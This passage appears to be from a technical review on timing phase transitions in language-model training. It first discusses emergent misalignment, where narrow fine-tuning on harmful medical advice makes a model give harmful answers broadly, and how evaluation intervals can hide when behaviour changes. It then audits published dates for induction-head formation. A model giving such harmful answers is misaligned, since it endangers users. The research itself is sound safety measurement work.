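The distinction between an internal change and a change in behaviour matters for safety. Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced this effect with a rank-one adapter, a very small addition to a model that changes one weight matrix along a single learned direction. They reported a phase transition in which this direction rotated quickly during training, and linked it to a transition in behaviour.

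An adapter's vector can rotate quickly even when the model changes little. Suppose a training step moves the vector by 0.1 at right angles to its current direction. The vector rotates by 45 degrees if its length is 0.1, but by only about 6 degrees if its length is 1. Adapters usually start with no effect and grow, so their directions can change quickly while their effect is still small. The vector may also point in a harmful direction before it is long enough to change the model's answers. Researchers should therefore track the vector's length and its effect on behaviour as well as its angle.

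Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, compared the distributions of a model's answers during this kind of fine-tuning and used another language model to judge properties such as alignment. They found that behaviour changed later than the peak in the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) indicated. A developer who tested the model only at that peak could therefore conclude too early that fine-tuning had not changed its behaviour.

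How much later the behavioural change appears depends partly on the evaluation interval. A training program can record the gradient norm at every step, whereas a behavioural test needs a checkpoint, generated answers and a judge. If the test runs every 10 steps, a delay of less than 10 steps could be an artifact of that interval. If the test has only eight prompts, a change on one of them moves the share of harmful answers by up to 12.5 percentage points, which can make a gradual spread across prompts look abrupt.

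The threshold can add a further delay. Suppose the weight changes that cause the behaviour follow a bell curve that peaks at step 200, with a standard deviation of 20 steps. Half of the total change has happened by step 200, and 90% by about step 226. If the rate of harmful answers is proportional to the accumulated change, a rule that requires 90% of the final rate puts the onset about 26 steps after the peak, although both dates describe the same gradual process.

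The gradient norm doesn't include the learning rate, so when the rate is falling, the largest weight updates can come before the largest gradients. A comparison of the internal and behavioural dates should therefore use the same runs, report the learning rate at both dates, and show the size of the updates alongside the gradient norm. Repeating the fine-tuning at a constant rate, with behavioural tests at every step around the suspected transition, would show whether the delay remains.

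## Audit a published date: induction heads

Several groups have dated the formation of induction heads, so we can try the checks from the earlier sections together on their results. An induction head continues repeated patterns. Suppose token B follows token A in a text, and A then appears again. A previous-token head in an early layer has already copied information about each token into the next position, so B's position contains a record that A came before it. The induction head, in a later layer, attends to B's position because that record matches the current token, and raises the probability that B comes next. An ordinary one-layer transformer can't do this, because the induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer.

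### The original evidence

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examined 34 transformers with up to 13 billion weights, one training run each. The team trained small models of one to six layers for 10,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens, and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps. They had only 14 or 15 checkpoints for each of six larger models, mostly at step numbers that doubled from one checkpoint to the next.

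"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gave models repeated random sequences and scored each head by how much of its attention went to the token it should copy. It also subtracted the loss on the 500th token of a text from the loss on the 50th to measure how much the model gains from the text in between. Early in training, this gain rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in models with more than one layer, and induction heads appeared at the same time. The total loss briefly fell faster, leaving a visible bump in the curve. Both scores are continuous, so a cutoff for correct answers can't have created the change. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of the gain.

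The date is less definite. The main text dates the change to 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, but the description of the small models gives 1 to 3 billion. Olsson and colleagues also chose the highlighted window using the slope of the gain, so another measure could give different limits. The larger models can't make the date more precise, because four of the six have checkpoints at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, and only one of these lies between 2.5 and 5 billion. The researchers acknowledge that with so few checkpoints, the coincidence of two changes is weaker evidence that they are connected.

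Whether the change counts as abrupt depends on the length of the run. The researchers describe the window as 1–2% of training for large models. In a small model's run of 10 billion tokens, a window of 2 to 2.5 billion tokens is 20–25% of training and contains 40 to 50 checkpoints. Single heads may have formed faster than that, but the overall change was spread over many checkpoints.

The researchers concluded that no scheduled change in training explained the event. However, the small models' warmup lasted for the first 1.5 billion tokens, so it overlapped with the range of 1 to 3 billion. An experiment that modified the network gives better evidence against the schedule. An attention head finds tokens by comparing labels called keys. The researchers mixed each token's key with that of the token before it, which does the work of a previous-token head. The modified one-layer models went through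 the event, while ordinary ones didn't, and the modified two-layer models went through it earlier than ordinary ones. The modified and ordinary models were trained in the same way, so warmup can't be the whole explanation.

### Two dates for Pythia

Howe tested five Pythia models with 70, 160 or 410 million weights, some trained on a version of the dataset without duplicates. The measures included the highest induction score of any head and the copy advantage, which is how much a model's loss falls when a random sequence repeats. Between 1.07 billion tokens and the next checkpoint, the induction score rose from 0.019 to 0.93 and the copy advantage from 0.022 to 9.7. Howe concludes that all five models change at about 2.1 billion tokens.

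In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu dates the same event to about 6 billion tokens in Pythia 1B. Xu's rule requires three heads whose attention to the token to be copied is at least 50 times a baseline level.

| | Howe | Xu |
|---|---|---|
| Model size (weights) | 70–410 million | 1 billion |
| Last tested checkpoint before the change | Step 512 (1.07 billion tokens) | Step 512 (1.07 billion tokens) |
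| First tested checkpoint after it | Step 1,000 (2.10 billion) | Step 3,000 (6.29 billion) |
| Onset that the data support | Between 1.1 and 2.1 billion | Between 1.1 and 6.3 billion |

The published dates differ by a factor of three, but Howe's interval lies within Xu's. If induction heads formed at 1.5 billion tokens in all six models, Howe would still report 2.1 billion and Xu 6.3 billion.

Another of Xu's measurements makes agreement more likely. Xu tested Pythia 1B at step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, to find out how high the attention scores could go by chance. The strongest induction head scored 125 times the baseline, while the highest score for a randomly chosen target was 7.3, so at least one strong induction head existed by then. Xu reports only the top head's score at that step, so we can't tell whether two more heads had passed 50.

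The lower limit is less secure for a single head. In one of Xu's tables, one head of the finished model's three-head induction circuit first passes the threshold by 0.5 billion tokens, two by 6 billion and all three by 80 billion. The 0.5 billion figure conflicts with the paper's statement that induction appears at about 6 billion. That head may have passed by chance, since random targets sometimes scored several hundred at later checkpoints. The date also depends heavily on the rule, since requiring every head of the final circuit to pass would put the onset at 80 billion tokens.

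The models differ in size, so a real difference in timing is still possible. Testing the published checkpoints of Pythia 1B at steps 1,000 and 2,000 could settle the question. If three heads pass Xu's threshold at step 1,000, both studies support the same interval. If they pass only later, the next step is to apply the three-head rule to Howe's smaller models too, to find out whether the size or the rule causes the difference.

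### Why five models share one date

The five models in Howe's test have the same checkpoints, so any onset after step 512 and up to step 1,000 gets the same date. The true onsets could differ by a factor of almost two. In Howe's own 30 small transformers, the latest onset came 1.31 times as late as the earliest. If a group with that spread falls at a random place on a logarithmic time axis, and neighbouring checkpoints are a factor of 1.95 apart, the chance that the whole group lands in one gap is

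1 − ln 1.31 / ln 1.95 ≈ 0.60.

The coincidence therefore rules out large differences between the models but not modest ones.

EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, also trained all the models with the same batch size and on the same data in the same order, except that it removed duplicates from the data for some models. The five results are therefore not independent tests of whether all language models change at this point.

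Public models have additional seeds, such as EleutherAI's *pythia 160m seed1*, and Baherwani and colleagues used ten runs per size. This contradicts Howe's premise that each configuration has only one run, which Howe gives as the reason public models can't be used to forecast onsets seed by seed. But the additional runs have the same wide gap between checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000, which would hide most differences between seeds if their onsets also fall there.

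### The event falls inside the warmup

EleutherAI's published configuration for the Pythia 1B model trained on deduplicated data sets the warmup to 1% of 143,000 steps, which is 1,430 steps or 3.0 billion tokens. If the other models used the same setting, all of Howe's onsets fell within the warmup, as did the appearance of the strong head that Xu found at step 1,000. With this setting, the learning rate was at 36% of its peak at step 512 and 70% at step 1,000.

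The end of the warmup can't have triggered the change, because it came later. But the length of the warmup may have affected the date. With a linear warmup of *W* steps,

summed learning rate after *t* steps = peak rate × *t*² / (2*W*), for *t* ≤ *W*.

Pythia's learning rate, summed over the first 512 steps, equals that of 92 steps at the peak rate. Summed over the first 1,000 steps, it equals that of 350. If the summed rate determined the onset, a model trained at the peak rate from the start would form induction heads between steps 92 and 350, though starting at that rate might destabilise training.

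The rising rate also affects how abrupt the change looks. Between the two checkpoints, the number of tokens roughly doubles but the summed rate grows 3.8-fold, so part of the speed-up could come from larger updates.

Induction heads can form without warmup, however. Hoogland and colleagues' language model, described earlier, formed them at a constant learning rate. To measure warmup's effect on Pythia, a researcher could repeat the first 2,000 steps of a small model with warmups of 700, 1,430 and 2,860 steps, using several seeds for each, and save a checkpoint every 10 steps.

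### Howe's controlled runs

Howe's main experiment avoids the problem of wide gaps between tests, because Howe tested its 30 small transformers often enough to measure leads of 25 to 50 steps. Each transformer had two layers and learned an artificial language with repeated passages. The distance between repetitions varied, so a model couldn't succeed by always copying from the same number of tokens back. The onset rule required a copy advantage of at least 2 at two successive tests, enough to make the right token about seven times as probable. The spread of onsets described earlier, from step 5,650 to 7,400, therefore reflects real differences between seeds.

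One of the outliers that made Howe abandon the half-of-maximum rule came late in a Pythia run. If the copy advantage levels off at 9.7 but a single late test gives 20, half of the maximum is 10, which only the outlier reaches. The rule then dates the onset to the outlier. The fixed level of 2 avoids this error because it doesn't depend on the maximum.

In all 30 runs, a previous-token head crossed its own threshold 825 to 1,125 steps before the model could copy. The seeds reached the two events in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The training loss predicted the order equally well, but only a median of 50 steps ahead, when the change was already under way. Howe used 15 seeds to calibrate a forecast interval 300 steps wide, which contained the onset in all of the other 15. With the rule fixed in advance, the forecast also held in 10 of 10 runs of a wider model and 9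 of 10 runs in a new language.

Howe also set up 15 runs in which induction couldn't develop, ten because their data had no repetition and five because the model had only one layer. None gave a false alarm. But in a language where the previous token was useful for other reasons, the previous-token head appeared in all ten runs that couldn't learn induction, so its appearance doesn't guarantee that induction will follow. Requiring a small improvement in copying at the same test removed these false alarms.

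The two components also appear in the same order in a larger public model. In the first generation of OLMo, Howe found a previous-token head at 8 billion tokens, when the copy advantage was only 0.71, and the copy advantage passed 2 by 12 billion. Xu's results for OLMo 1B seem to show the opposite order because Xu's date for previous-token heads requires 30 of them, although one can be enough for the mechanism. The model had three induction heads by 23 billion tokens and 30 previous-token heads only by 117 billion.

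The lead time between the two events, measured in training steps, depends on the training settings. Halving the learning rate made it 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long.

| Clock | Predicted stretch, half the learning rate | Predicted stretch, half the batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Summed learning rate | 2 | 1 |
| Tokens | 1 | 2 |
| Tokens × learning rate | 2 | 2 |
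| Observed by Howe | 2.27 | 2.35 |

Of these clocks, the product of tokens and learning rate fits best, though not exactly. Across 80 runs with various settings, Howe found a steadier pattern, in which the warning came after about 84% of the time to onset. The lead of 975 steps should therefore not be applied to another model, and even the 84% figure comes only from small transformers.

### Predicting the date from batch and context size

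Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider propose in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that two settings determine the date. If *B* is the number of sequences in a batch and *C* the number of tokens in each, their fitted equation is

onset in steps = *e*^13.26 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62).

Pythia used batches of 1,024 sequences with 2,048 tokens each, so the equation gives about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens. Howe still found almost no induction at step 512. Aoyama and colleagues date the start of the rise, while Howe dates when the score crosses a threshold. But the score was still nearly flat at step 512, so the equation's date is probably too early by at least a quarter.

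The reported correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed onsets in tokens makes the equation look more accurate than it is, because both values include the known number of tokens per step, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million. For models left out of the fit, the equation explained 77–93% of the variation in onsets measured in steps.

They also conclude that model size doesn't matter, but under their 95% interval, a model ten times as large could form induction heads in anywhere from 26% fewer steps to 33% more. Six of the 35 models in the fit, including every one with more than 350 million weights, were Pythia models. Their shared checkpoints may make their onsets look more alike than they are. Baherwani and colleagues found earlier average onsets in larger Pythia models, which suggests that size may matter, but success on their single prompt may require more than an induction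 head.

The learning-rate schedule also complicates the comparison. Aoyama and colleagues trained all their own models on 1 billion tokens, so larger batches meant fewer steps and a faster decline in the learning rate. With 16 sequences of 64 tokens, induction heads formed about 2% of the way through the run, when the rate was near its peak. With 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, they formed about 43% of the way through, when a cosine schedule falling to zero would put the rate at roughly 60% of its peak. The estimated effect of batch size therefore includes some effect of the schedule, which may be one reason it differs from Howe's result. The equation predicts that halving the batch size multiplies the number of steps to onset by 1.29. In Howe's runs, that number more than doubled if the warning still came at about 84% of the time to onset.

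Doubling the context length brings the onset forward by 35% when training is measured in steps but delays it by 30% when measured in tokens. In a simplified copying task, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that the time to onset grows with the square of the context length. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another recall task. They suggest that longer passages of natural text contain more repetitions to learn from, while in artificial tasks a longer context mainly makes the right token harder to find.

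OLMo is the clearest exception to the equation. Aoyama and colleagues expected induction heads to have formed before its first checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens. For a model trained on about 4 million tokens per step, their equation predicts onset at little more than 1 billion tokens. Howe's measurements place it between 8 and 12 billion. A longer warmup, different data or a different network design could explain the difference, but the equation uses only batch and context size.

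### Which claims survive

| Claim | Result of the audit | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads exist and form during training | Survives | Removing them reduces the gain from context in small models, and they appear in several model families |
| They form at a particular number of tokens | Survives only as an interval for a particular run | The onset is 1.1–2.1 billion tokens in Howe's Pythia models, 1.1–6.3 billion under Xu's rule for Pythia 1B, and 8–12 billion in OLMo |
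| They form abruptly | Partly survives | Continuous scores rise quickly, but the Pythia transition could have taken anything from a few steps to about 1 billion tokens, during a rising learning rate |
| A previous-token head comes first | Survives for the first such head | The order held in all 30 of Howe's main runs and in OLMo, but a previous-token head can also form without induction following |
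| The date is the same across models | Doesn't survive as a general claim | Pythia's agreement partly reflects shared checkpoints and settings, seeds differ in Howe's runs, and OLMo is several times later |
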